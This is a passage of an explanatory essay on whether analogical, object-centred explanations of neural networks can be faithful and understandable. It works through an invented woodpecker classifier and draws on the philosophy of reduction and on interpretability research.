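# Whether analogical, object-centred explanations of AI models are faithful and understandable to people

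## What is an analogical, object-centred explanation, and why might it be both faithful and understandable?

An explanation of an AI model describes how the model turns inputs into outputs. It can use numbers, or it can use things a person already knows, such as the parts of a bird, a past case or a more familiar machine. An explanation is *object-centred* if its units are things, parts or properties that a person can recognise and name. It is *analogical* if it explains how the model works or decides by comparing it to a case or system the person already knows. Many explanations are both. Interpretability researchers, who study how to explain models in terms that humans understand, disagree about whether such explanations are ever true of the model, and about whether people who read one learn anything about the model or merely feel better informed.

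Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn one list of numbers into another. If the input is a photograph, the input list holds the colour of every pixel and the output list holds a score for each possible answer. Layers of small units lie between the two lists. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, often replaces a negative total with zero, and passes on the result, called its *activation*. The weights come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, people don't learn how a network works just by building it.

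In an invented example, the last step of a bird classifier depends on only two activations. One rises with the amount of red on top of the bird's head, and the other with the amount of tree bark around the bird. For one photograph, the red activation is 2 and the bark activation is 3. The classifier multiplies red by a weight of 1.5 and bark by a weight of 0.1, adds the products to get 3.3, and outputs "woodpecker", its answer for any total above 2.

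That arithmetic is a *low-level explanation*, an account in terms of weights, activations and sums. "It saw a red crown" is a *high-level explanation*, an account in terms of larger units such as concepts, objects or steps of an algorithm. In a real network, each larger unit corresponds to many weights and activations, and the activations are unlabelled.

The low-level explanation of real networks is already complete, but it hardly helps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, yet they still cannot say why a network handles new inputs the way it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm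 that reaches it, and the machinery that carries the algorithm out. Researchers know almost everything about a network's machinery, which is its multiplications, but they still lack an account of its algorithm.

Explanations in familiar terms take four main forms, shown here with the invented classifier:

- A verbal analogy likens the model to a familiar system: "it works like a birdwatcher ticking off field marks".
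- A similar part or case points to something the model has met before: "this crown looks like the crown in that training photograph".
- A named concept or object gives the property that counted: "the red crown counted towards woodpecker".
- A labelled internal feature puts a name on a pattern of activation: "this unit responds to red crowns, and it was active".

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah develops a detailed verbal analogy between a neural network and a computer program that exists only as machine code. The weights correspond to the code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Understanding an unfamiliar program requires working out which parts of memory hold which variables, so Olah infers that understanding a network requires breaking its activations into pieces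 that can have meaning on their own. He calls these pieces *features* and gives a "car detector" as an easy example. But he is uneasy about defining features as properties that people can name, because that would exclude any feature people don't understand.

A model can be designed to explain its predictions by pointing to similar cases. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) mentions prototype networks, which predict by finding similar training examples, so the model's structure supplies the explanation. The alternative is to train any network and compute an explanation afterwards. Madsen and colleagues add that developers usually constrain only part of a prototype network, and the rest is as opaque as any other network.

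### True, convincing, understood

If we swap the two weights of the invented classifier, so that red counts for 0.1 and bark for 1.5, the same photograph scores 4.7 and the answer is still "woodpecker". A user who asks why might get the same explanation as before, "it saw a red crown", and find it just as convincing, because the bird does have a red crown and a field guide would mention it. But the explanation is now false, because the altered classifier relies mainly on the bark in the background. If we paint out the red, the original classifier's total drops from 3.3 to 0.3 and its answer changes, while the altered classifier's total drops only from 4.7 to 4.5 and its answer stays the same.

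An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model produces its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Madsen and colleagues warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in a model. A researcher in Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible* raises the same doubt about a model that recognises dogs: "Maybe it learned that all white objects are dogs." In their polemic on explainable AI (XAI), *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. A red crown justifies the answer "woodpecker" for both invented classifiers, but explains it for only one.

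Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness requires that, for inputs from a stated set *D*, the activations *s*ᵢ that follow from the explanation at each layer *i* are close to the model's own activations *x*ᵢ. Suppose that every woodpecker in *D* has a red crown and clings to a trunk, and that no other bird in *D* does either. The rule "red crown, therefore woodpecker" then reproduces the outputs of both classifiers, and only explanatory faithfulness distinguishes between them. But "It saw a red crown" contains no numbers for any layer, so somebody must establish which activations represent the crown before testing for explanatory faithfulness.

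*Understanding*, in the sense that an experiment can measure, is the ability to predict and reason correctly about the model. For example, a reader who believes the classifier relies on the red crown will expect it to answer "woodpecker" when the woodpecker sits on a garden feeder against the sky. That is right for the original classifier, whose total is 3, and wrong for the altered one, whose total is 0.2. The reader feels equally well informed in either case, so that feeling can't be used to measure understanding. Faithfulness alone isn't enough for understanding either. A printout of a billion weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict a single answer from it.

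### The argument in four premises

Several authors supply parts of an argument that one explanation can be faithful and understandable at once. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. People understand unfamiliar things through familiar objects and relations.
2. A high-level description can be a true explanation.
3. Networks contain structure that such descriptions fit.
4. People who receive such descriptions can then reason correctly about the model.

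Premises 2 and 3 are meant to make the explanation faithful, and premises 1 and 4 to make it understandable. But a network could have a true high-level description in units that nobody would recognise. Premises 2 and 3 would then hold, but the description wouldn't help people understand the network. The argument therefore needs a stronger version of premise 3, in which the descriptions that fit the network are the same ones that use familiar objects and relations.

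Premise 1 is usually given little defence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a version of it, that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations its reader starts with. Olah relies on it when he remarks how useful variable names are to programmers. Neither work shows that familiar *objects* are indispensable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts with effort. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that familiar terms are a good starting point.

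Even some sceptics of mechanistic interpretability support Premise 2. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think that the attempt to trace mechanisms inside networks has failed. They point out that meteorologists do not follow single molecules and psychologists do not count neurons, and they want researchers to study AI models from the top down too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept high-level explanations, but only if they match the network's algorithm stage by stage.

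Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for premise 3 by saying that a network must have learned regularities in its training data if it handles new inputs well. These regularities make a shorter description possible, much as an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Olah treats premise 3 as a working assumption and thinks interpretability depends on it.

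The Boston University researcher nearly states premise 4 when she says that if an explanation reflects the real decision process, "humans should be able to predict what's going to happen next". Her team counted how often people could predict whether the machine would be right or wrong. This turns premise 4 into a test of faithfulness, but poor predictions don't show that an explanation is false, because people may have failed to understand a true one.

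Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to stating the whole argument. Their thesis is that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. That people can understand them is a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They say it would be false if there were "alien concepts", which matter to the network's computation but cannot be translated into terms humans understand. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, present a method that aims to be both faithful and understandable. They compute how strongly a neuron counts in favour of a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. They report that interventions guided by these reasons change the output as expected, which is evidence of faithfulness. The seven properties they claim for the method do not include helping people who read the reasons predict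 the network better.

### The compression objection

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of a model with the size of an explanation. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, which take up terabytes for advanced models. An explanation that a person can hold in mind runs to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the model is about a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture the model, they argue, developers could probably have made the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They cite a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said much the same about recognising pedestrians. He said that if there were simple rules for it, somebody would have solved the problem ages ago.

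They also argue that a summary leaves out the long tail of odd cases, which account for much of a model's complexity. No simple rule gives the right answer in these cases, which are often the ones where a failure does harm. They cite a warning from Bob Rehder of New York University that explaining makes learners look for general patterns and so overlook exceptions. This objection doesn't affect premise 2, but it challenges premise 3, because no short description fits the network across its long tail, and premise 4, because a reader who trusts the short description will go wrong on the exceptions.

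A network's size does not by itself rule out a short, faithful explanation. A telephone directory is large, but "names in alphabetical order, each with its number" fully explains how it works. Some of a network's bulk may likewise be particulars stored for a procedure that could be described briefly. Many explanations also concern only one decision, such as "It saw a red crown" for one photograph, and these can easily be both short and true. Freiesleben and König argue that explanations have to be simple, so none will be faithful to every aspect of a model, and people need several kinds that cover different aspects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision.

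The point about odd cases is harder to answer. An account that is faithful for one photograph does not show where the red crown stops mattering, which a person needs to know before seeing the next photograph. Narrowing the explanation keeps it faithful but means giving up premise 4.

Others draw different conclusions from the growth of models. Olah tells readers not to expect short explanations, and compares the job to taking apart a large, complicated program such as an operating system, which people often manage in the end. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the view that faithful explanations grow along with the systems until they are useless. He argues that people built these systems, which are closed and deterministic, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged by those. This is encouraging,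 but it is thin evidence, since researchers already have full access to every weight. Sarkar, of Microsoft Research, accepts that explanation may never keep up with complexity, but finds this less of a problem than it seems because models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect. That is a reason to keep using models, but it does not help anyone who wants a faithful explanation.

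### The objection against fitting explanations to intuition

Freiesleben and König worry about how researchers come to believe in their explanations. A typical paper shows a heatmap, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered, and readers find it convincing because the marked pixels lie where a person would look. If researchers keep only the methods that convince readers, they over-fit explanations to human intuition, and the explanations can stop matching the model without anyone noticing. In the extreme case, the "explainer" has access to a single prediction but not to the model's weights, so it could write "it saw a red crown" about either of the invented classifiers.

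This doesn't refute premise 3, but it removes a popular reason for believing it. It also reveals a drawback to premise 1, because the more readily people accept an explanation in terms of familiar objects, the less we can learn about the network from their acceptance.

They also dispute premise 3, arguing that networks need not learn human concepts at all. Some training techniques penalise reliance on individual neurons and so spread information across many of them. Humans share concepts partly because they have to communicate, but models don't have to do this in training. For a simple classification task, a shortcut will often do, as bark did for the altered classifier. They give the example of a neuron in a bird classifier that is active when wings are present, but whose removal changes the predictions little or not at all. So a neuron's activity can correlate with a concept that plays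 no part in the decision, and labelling the neuron with that concept would be plausible but unfaithful.

How far this applies depends on the network. The argument from communication looks weaker for language models, because their training data are largely text that people wrote to communicate. But the wing neuron example is a reason to be cautious about any labelled feature that nobody has tested by switching it off. Freiesleben and König want researchers to insist on faithful explanations, which they do not rule out, and to stop accepting intuitive ones in their place.

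### Explanations that no human reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, drops the requirement that people be able to understand an explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman describes an explanation as something written in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm uses it to estimate facts about the network's behaviour, such as how often its outputs would be catastrophic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* likewise describes a mathematical kind of explanation rather than one in natural language.

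Neyman illustrates the use of such an explanation with a case that people *can* follow. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Knowing that the conditions are independent reduces this to about three million, because each condition's probability can be estimated separately.

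ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same running time. Averaging the output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The explanation must be no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's list of weights. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it has not tried resemble those it has. It must also succeed on average over many questions about the network, since an explanation that served only one question could just contain the answer.

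ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes to search for such explanations. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a procedure for checking candidates, finding one becomes a search problem, which a computer might solve while the network is being trained. The post includes a caricature that comes close to an object-centred explanation, in which a single "human neuron" is active when a person stands in front of a camera and leads the model to predict a face in the picture. Such a neuron would distinguish a real person from a camera that somebody had tampered with. ARC does not expect to find anything so tidy, and it considers finding an explanation that humans can understand significantly harder than finding any explanation at all.

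ARC agrees that networks contain structure but rejects the demanding form of premise 3, at least for a network as a whole, because it expects most of the structure to be too complex for people to understand. It doesn't need premises 1 and 4, since its approach doesn't require human understanding. But Neyman contrasts his goal of a full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that almost everyone else in the field pursues. Even if ARC is right about the network as a whole, a partial explanation in familiar terms could be faithful to the part it covers.

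The alternative is also far from replacing explanations that people can read. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that beats sampling on a simple kind of network with random weights. It sometimes estimates, to within 30 per cent, probabilities a hundred times smaller than those sampling can detect with a similar amount of computation. But ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that are still uninterpreted. An ARC researcher writes in a 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that the organisation does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying learned structure and using it.

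## Can a description above the level of the weights be a true explanation?

Premise 2 of the argument is that a high-level description can be a true explanation. One reason to doubt this is that the woodpecker classifier's multiplications determine every answer it gives, so "it saw a red crown" can look like a loose way of talking for people who can't follow the arithmetic. Philosophers have argued over the same doubt for decades, mostly about biology, psychology and economics. Organisms, people and markets all consist of particles, and *reductionists* hold that physics could in principle explain everything those fields explain. Their opponents think some good explanations exist only at the higher level.

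### Deriving one science from another

Millikan gives a kitchen example of reduction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. To derive this from chemistry, we identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. A little theory about how atoms bond then shows that the mixture will give off carbon dioxide.

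Ernest Nagel set two conditions for such a derivation, which Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, calls definability and derivability. The terms of the higher-level theory must be definable in lower-level terms, though an empirical discovery of the form "baking soda if and only if NaHCO₃" is good enough. The higher-level laws must then follow from the lower-level ones. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, writes the pattern out in symbols. Suppose that a higher-level science has the law S₁x → S₂x, meaning that any situation of kind S₁ brings about one of kind S₂. The law reduces to physics if and only if there are physical kinds P₁ and P₂ for which all of these are laws too:

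- S₁x ⇄ P₁x
- S₂x ⇄ P₂x
- P₁x → P₂x

The formulas with two-way arrows are *bridge laws*, so called because each contains a term from both sciences.

*Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (Oppenheim and Putnam, 1958) proposed that all of science might reduce to physics in stages. It distinguished six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Things on each level consist of things from the level below, and a *microreduction* explains the wholes by a theory of their parts. The lower-level theory has to explain every observation that the higher-level theory explains and be at least as well systematised, but it doesn't have to define the higher-level theory's terms. Microreductions chain together, so psychology could reduce to particle physics by way of cells and molecules, even though working out one person's behaviour directly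 from their particles would be hopeless. Oppenheim and Putnam thought the evidence made this a reasonable working hypothesis, but did not claim to have proved it.

Oppenheim and Putnam noticed that an explanation in terms of parts can be trivial. If someone defines "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, they can "explain" why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To prevent this, Oppenheim and Putnam allow each level only the terms that scientists normally use for things on that level. Labels for the units of a neural network can be trivial in the same way. If "woodpecker unit" just means a unit that is active when the network answers "woodpecker", the label doesn't explain the answer.

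Successful reduction does not make the higher-level account false. A cook who says the batter bubbled because of the lemon juice is right, and the chemistry shows why. Sometimes the lower-level theory corrects the higher-level one slightly. Newton's theory yields Kepler's laws of planetary motion only approximately, and only if the sun is much heavier than the planets and they are all far apart. Lugg still counts this as a reduction, since Newton's theory explains why Kepler's laws work as well as they do. So premise 2 is compatible with reductionism, at least in its classical form.

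### The peg and the board

In *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, Putnam (1973) argued against the view he had defended with Oppenheim. His best-known argument is about a peg and a board, for which Sober (1999) gives measurements in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. The board has a round hole 1 inch in diameter and a square hole with 1-inch sides. The peg is a cube with 15/16-inch sides. Putnam asks why the peg goes through the square hole and not the round one.

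Geometry quickly explains why the peg fits through the square hole but not the round one. The peg's sides are shorter than the sides of the square hole, so it fits. But a face of the peg measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, diagonally, which is too wide for a 1-inch circle, and both peg and board are rigid, so neither will give way. In principle, a physicist could instead list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, apply the laws of particle physics, and compute every path that the peg might take. Some paths would lead through the square hole and none through the round one. As Lugg reports the argument, Putnam allows that such a deduction may exist but denies that it explains anything, because it hides the relevant facts among a mass of irrelevant ones.

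Sober notes that Putnam, in a later paper, approvingly quotes the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who wrote that "a good explanation is invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". If you shift one molecule of the peg, the particle description is no longer true of it, but the peg still goes through the same hole, and the geometrical description is still true and still explains why. An explanation with too much detail answers a narrower question than the one you asked, because it tells you why this exact arrangement of particles got through rather than why the peg did.

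Sober replies that other people may have good reasons to be interested in the particles, even if Putnam is not. An account of the particles is still an explanation, even if it gives more detail than you wanted. He contrasts it with the suggestion that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green. That suggestion is wrong because the colour, unlike the particles, has no effect on where the peg goes. Likewise, scientists who look for the ingredients of smoke that cause cancer are finding out why smoking causes cancer, even if those ingredients differ between cigarettes.

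Putnam's further claim is that a more general explanation is objectively better, because scientists look for laws. Sober answers that this cuts both ways. There may be laws about particles too, and laws that connect particles with pegs. A law about one arrangement of particles covers fewer cases than the geometry does, but it goes deeper, and he doesn't see why it should be worse for that. (People's liking for reductive explanations doesn't settle the matter, since they might like them for bad reasons.)

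I find it hard to see an objective winner here, but premise 2 doesn't need one.

Sober defends the reductionist thesis that physics can also explain any single event that a higher-level science can explain. This assumes that the higher-level science does explain the event.

His contrast separates two faults in explanations of neural networks. A printout of every weight includes too much detail. "It saw a red crown" is short and easy to follow, but as an explanation of the altered classifier that relies on bark, it resembles the green peg explanation, because red makes almost no difference to that classifier's total.

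### Many ways to build the same thing

Fodor argues against the bridge laws. His example is Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good because people spend debased coins and keep sound ones. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, a view Fodor calls *token physicalism*. But a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every kind of money people could ever use, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thinks it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchange matched any kind that physicists recognise, though he admits that this is an empirical bet and not a proof. If he is right, economists can state a true generalisation that has no counterpart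 among the laws of physics.

Philosophers call a property *multiply realisable* if different physical arrangements can produce it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cash register, whose job is to add. It might represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and run on gears or silicon. "It adds" is true of all these machines. "It carries a one when a column passes nine" is true of a decimal register but false of a binary one, although both give 101 for 89 + 12. A high-level description can therefore be false even when every output fits it.

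The woodpecker classifier is multiply realisable too. Doubling every weight leading into the unit for red raises its activation for the photograph from 2 to 4. Halving the weight that the classifier applies to that activation, from 1.5 to 0.75, then keeps the unit's contribution to the total at 3 (4 × 0.75 instead of 2 × 1.5). The total for every other photograph also stays the same. Multiplying and dividing by any other positive number would also work, so infinitely many sets of weights make the same classifier, and "Red counts heavily towards woodpecker" is true of them all.

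Millikan argues, however, that if psychological terms name properties that can be realised in different ways, no single science can deal with everything that has them, so human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences. Similarly, two networks might both respond to red crowns, but by different means, and disagree about unusual photographs. An explanation that is true of one would then be a poor guide to the other.

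A description can be true without explaining anything. Many things are transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but Fodor observes that no science has a law about things that end up there. Similarly, a label could fit a network's activations perfectly and still not explain anything.

Putnam also argued for the independence of the higher levels from the example of capitalism. The laws of a capitalist economy depend on circumstances that are accidental from the point of view of physics, and nobody could deduce from the structure of the brain that capitalism exists. Lugg objects that the pressure of a gas also depends partly on its container, which the laws governing molecules don't specify, yet people still say that the theory of heat reduces to the theory of molecules. Similarly, a network's weights don't determine which photographs people will show it, so an explanation of how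 it usually behaves must include some facts about its inputs, whichever level the explanation is on.

### Patterns that save work

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test of whether a higher-level description describes something real. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit, and Dennett cares especially about patterns that let people predict. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that happens. But one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Somebody who knows only the rules must update every cell in the area 400 times to find out where a glider will be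 after 400 steps, while somebody who knows about gliders can predict immediately that it will be 100 squares along the diagonal, unless it hits something.

Dennett accepts occasional mistakes in exchange for a shorter description. He also allows that two people may find different real patterns in the same data, and that one pattern may be simpler but more often wrong.

His test is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only the cells are real, but an explanation can pass it without being faithful. If red crowns and tree trunks always occur together in the photographs, "red crown, therefore woodpecker" is a real pattern in the answers of both invented classifiers, even the one that relies on bark. A faithful explanation also has to fit a pattern in the activations.

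### Does the low level do all the work?

Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* threatens premise 2 more directly, because it implies that higher-level properties have no causal role of their own. Kim was writing about minds, but the argument can be restated for the classifier. Suppose that detecting a red crown causes the answer "woodpecker". The detection depends entirely on certain activations and weights, which are already enough to produce the answer by multiplication. It would be strange if every answer had two separate and sufficient causes, as when two gunmen shoot a victim at the same instant. So the detection either has no effect on the answer or is nothing over and above the activations and weights.

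For a single photograph, the sensible reply is to accept the second option. Detecting the crown is a certain pattern of activation, so "it saw a red crown" and the arithmetic describe one cause in two ways. An object-centred explanation doesn't require a crown detector separate from the network. This reply helps less with generalisations, because the same high-level property may correspond to many different low-level patterns.

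In his reply to Kim, Fodor asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes him to be asking how other sciences can have laws of their own if physics is complete. Loewer thinks Fodor wavers between an epistemological reading of their independence, which concerns what people can discover and explain, and a metaphysical reading, which concerns the laws themselves. Premise 2 needs only the epistemological reading. A high-level explanation has to be true and to identify what made the difference, but the units it mentions needn't have powers that the weights lack.

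People disagree about what made the difference, and Stephen Yablo's principle of *proportionality* is one way to decide. Under this principle, a cause should be specific enough for its effect and no more specific. Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at something scarlet. It would also have pecked at something crimson, so the cause is that the thing was red. Red and scarlet don't compete to be the cause in the way Kim feared, because being scarlet is one way of being red.

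In the woodpecker photograph, the bark contributes 0.3, so the total passes 2 whenever the red activation is above about 1.13. "There was a good deal of red on its head" is therefore about the right explanation. "The red activation was exactly 2" is too specific, and "There was some colour on its head" is too broad, because a blue crest wouldn't have raised the activation.

James Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* is easier to turn into an experiment. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant if changing them makes no further difference to the effect once you hold the high-level facts fixed, though they may matter a great deal otherwise. If you rearrange the peg's molecules but keep its shape, size and rigidity the same, it will still go through only the square hole. Unlike the green paint, though, the molecules do affect shape, size and rigidity. So the molecules can be causes,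 as Sober argues, and still add nothing once you know the geometry, as Putnam argues.

Sober objects that nobody can run tests of this kind in reverse, because you can't change the peg's size while leaving every particle as it was. Comparing the two tests therefore can't show that the size is a cause and the particles are not. Sober seems right, but conditional irrelevance doesn't require the comparison to show this, because it concerns which details you can leave out of an explanation, not which ones are causes.

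Michael Strevens reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the low-level details. He takes the full causal story of an event, then removes details or makes them vaguer as long as the story still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. In the peg example, this removes even the exact width of 15/16 inch. Any rigid square peg with sides between about 0.71 inch and 1 inch will fit the square hole, but its diagonal is longer than 1 inch, so it won't fit the round one. Strevens doesn't allow the process to end in a list of unrelated mechanisms joined by "or". If a unit responds to red crowns by one route and to red berries by an unrelated one, a single label for both would hide two difference-makers.

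### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Fodor and Nagel both discuss laws, but people who study neural networks usually want to know about parts. They can draw on the work of philosophers of biology and neuroscience such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their approach. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, researchers divide the system into parts that each contribute to it, and show how they combine. Each part can have a mechanism of its own. For example, a neuron's firing may be one simple step in a larger account, and the opening and closing of ion channels may explain the firing. No level is uniquely mechanistic, and lower levels are not more real than higher ones. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks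 and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that AI researchers should study networks much as biologists study organisms. The goal is to find a network's *functional organisation*, meaning what its parts do and how they together produce its behaviour. They don't think that explaining decisions one at a time will ever reveal this. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If you stick a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP used the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

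Their main case is work by Olah and his colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. Some neurons seemed to respond to curves. The researchers followed the connections back towards the input and found that simple edge-like detectors feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. To rule out the possibility that these neurons had only learned a few particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves, and found that fill and colour made no difference. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following this account, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

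The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm fits into a few English sentences, which answers the compression objection for at least one circuit. The hand-built network is the most persuasive evidence, because it probably wouldn't have behaved like the original if the description had left out something important. Still, detecting curves is much simpler than recognising woodpeckers, and the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the circuit. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network, which makes it less complex than it looks, and that researchers don't need to explain it at the level of individual parameters. Their reply makes explaining large networks seem less hopeless, but it doesn't show how often the attempt will succeed.

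### Four conditions and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter about what counts. They set four conditions on an explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the neural network alone, not a larger system that also includes search tools or other models.
- It is *ontic*: it refers to real entities, and not to convenient fictions that help people predict.
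- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it follows the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

"It saw a red crown" doesn't meet these conditions, because it identifies no part of the network and skips every step between the crown and the answer. If researchers found the activations that represent the crown and traced their effects, it could summarise an explanation that does. "It works like a birdwatcher" is further from meeting them, since the network contains no birdwatcher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also excludes explanations that cite a general law without tracing the causes, so it would exclude an appeal to a law such as Gresham's. They don't consider the explanations it excludes useless. Fodor's defence of higher-level science covers many explanations that would fail their conditions.

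Ayonrinde and Jaburi also disagree with Williams and colleagues about how many correct explanations a network has. They aim at an ideal explanation in terms of the network's learned structure, and argue that there is only one. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is "One True Decomposition". They discuss sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features. Depending on the researchers' settings, sparse autoencoders yield a few broad features or many narrow ones, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues think this may be no worse than biologists studying both organs and cells, though researchers often treat it as a defect. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

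Williams and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here. A network can contain both a broad feature and a narrow one, just as the peg can have both a shape and molecules. But if many decompositions are acceptable, a researcher can pick the one with the most familiar labels. That is harmless only if the decomposition must also hold up in experiments on the network.

Whether a high-level explanation is true is a separate question from whether scientists can use it. Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether they can use it depends on their skills and concepts, which change over time. Preferring simple theories is also no evidence that the truth is simple.

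Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism to connect truth with understanding. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form limits this claim to *most* of what is important. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the principle on the Church–Turing thesis in computer science and the related idea that any universal computer can simulate any other, and they suggest that some minds may similarly be universal explainers.

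The principle is attractive, but nobody can test it yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class undefined and offer no arguments that the principle is true. Kästner and Crook argue that networks are unlikely to be beyond human grasp, because biologists have repeatedly made sense of unfamiliar systems by inventing new concepts. This gives some reason to expect that researchers can understand networks, but less reason to expect that networks can be explained in concepts ordinary users already have. Even if the weak form of the principle is true, the behaviour that remains unexplained could include the rare failures that people most want to foresee.

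Philosophy can establish that high-level explanations are possible and that a complete low-level account of the same event doesn't make them false, but not that a given network has a high-level explanation. Suppose somebody gives thousands of bird photographs random labels and trains a network until it gets every label right. The network may simply memorise the labels. It would then answer "woodpecker" for one photograph without relying on the crown, the bark or anything else that this photograph shares with the others under that label. Changing the rest of the picture while keeping any of those properties fixed may well change the answer. The only accurate account might be little more than a list of the photographs and their labels. To find out whether a given network is like this, researchers have to hold the supposed high-level facts fixed, vary the rest of the network and see whether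 the output changes. The theory of causal abstraction provides a precise version of roughly this test.

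## Can an analogy or a simplification be accurate although it is literally false?

The woodpecker classifier contains no birdwatcher, so "it works like a birdwatcher ticking off field marks" describes something that isn't there. The simplification "only the red crown mattered" is also strictly false of the original classifier, because the bark contributed 0.3 to the total of 3.3. If faithful explanations had to be true word for word, analogies would never qualify and simplifications rarely would. But scientists routinely explain real things with frictionless planes, infinite populations and other things that don't exist.

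### What carries over

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, divided analogies into three parts in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. The *positive* analogy consists of the properties both are known to share, such as moving and colliding. The *negative* analogy consists of known differences, such as the balls' colours. The *neutral* analogy consists of properties of the balls that molecules may or may not share. Hesse thought the neutral part made analogies useful in research, because it suggests what to look for next.

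Olah's comparison between interpreting a network and reverse-engineering a program that exists only as machine code divides up roughly like this:

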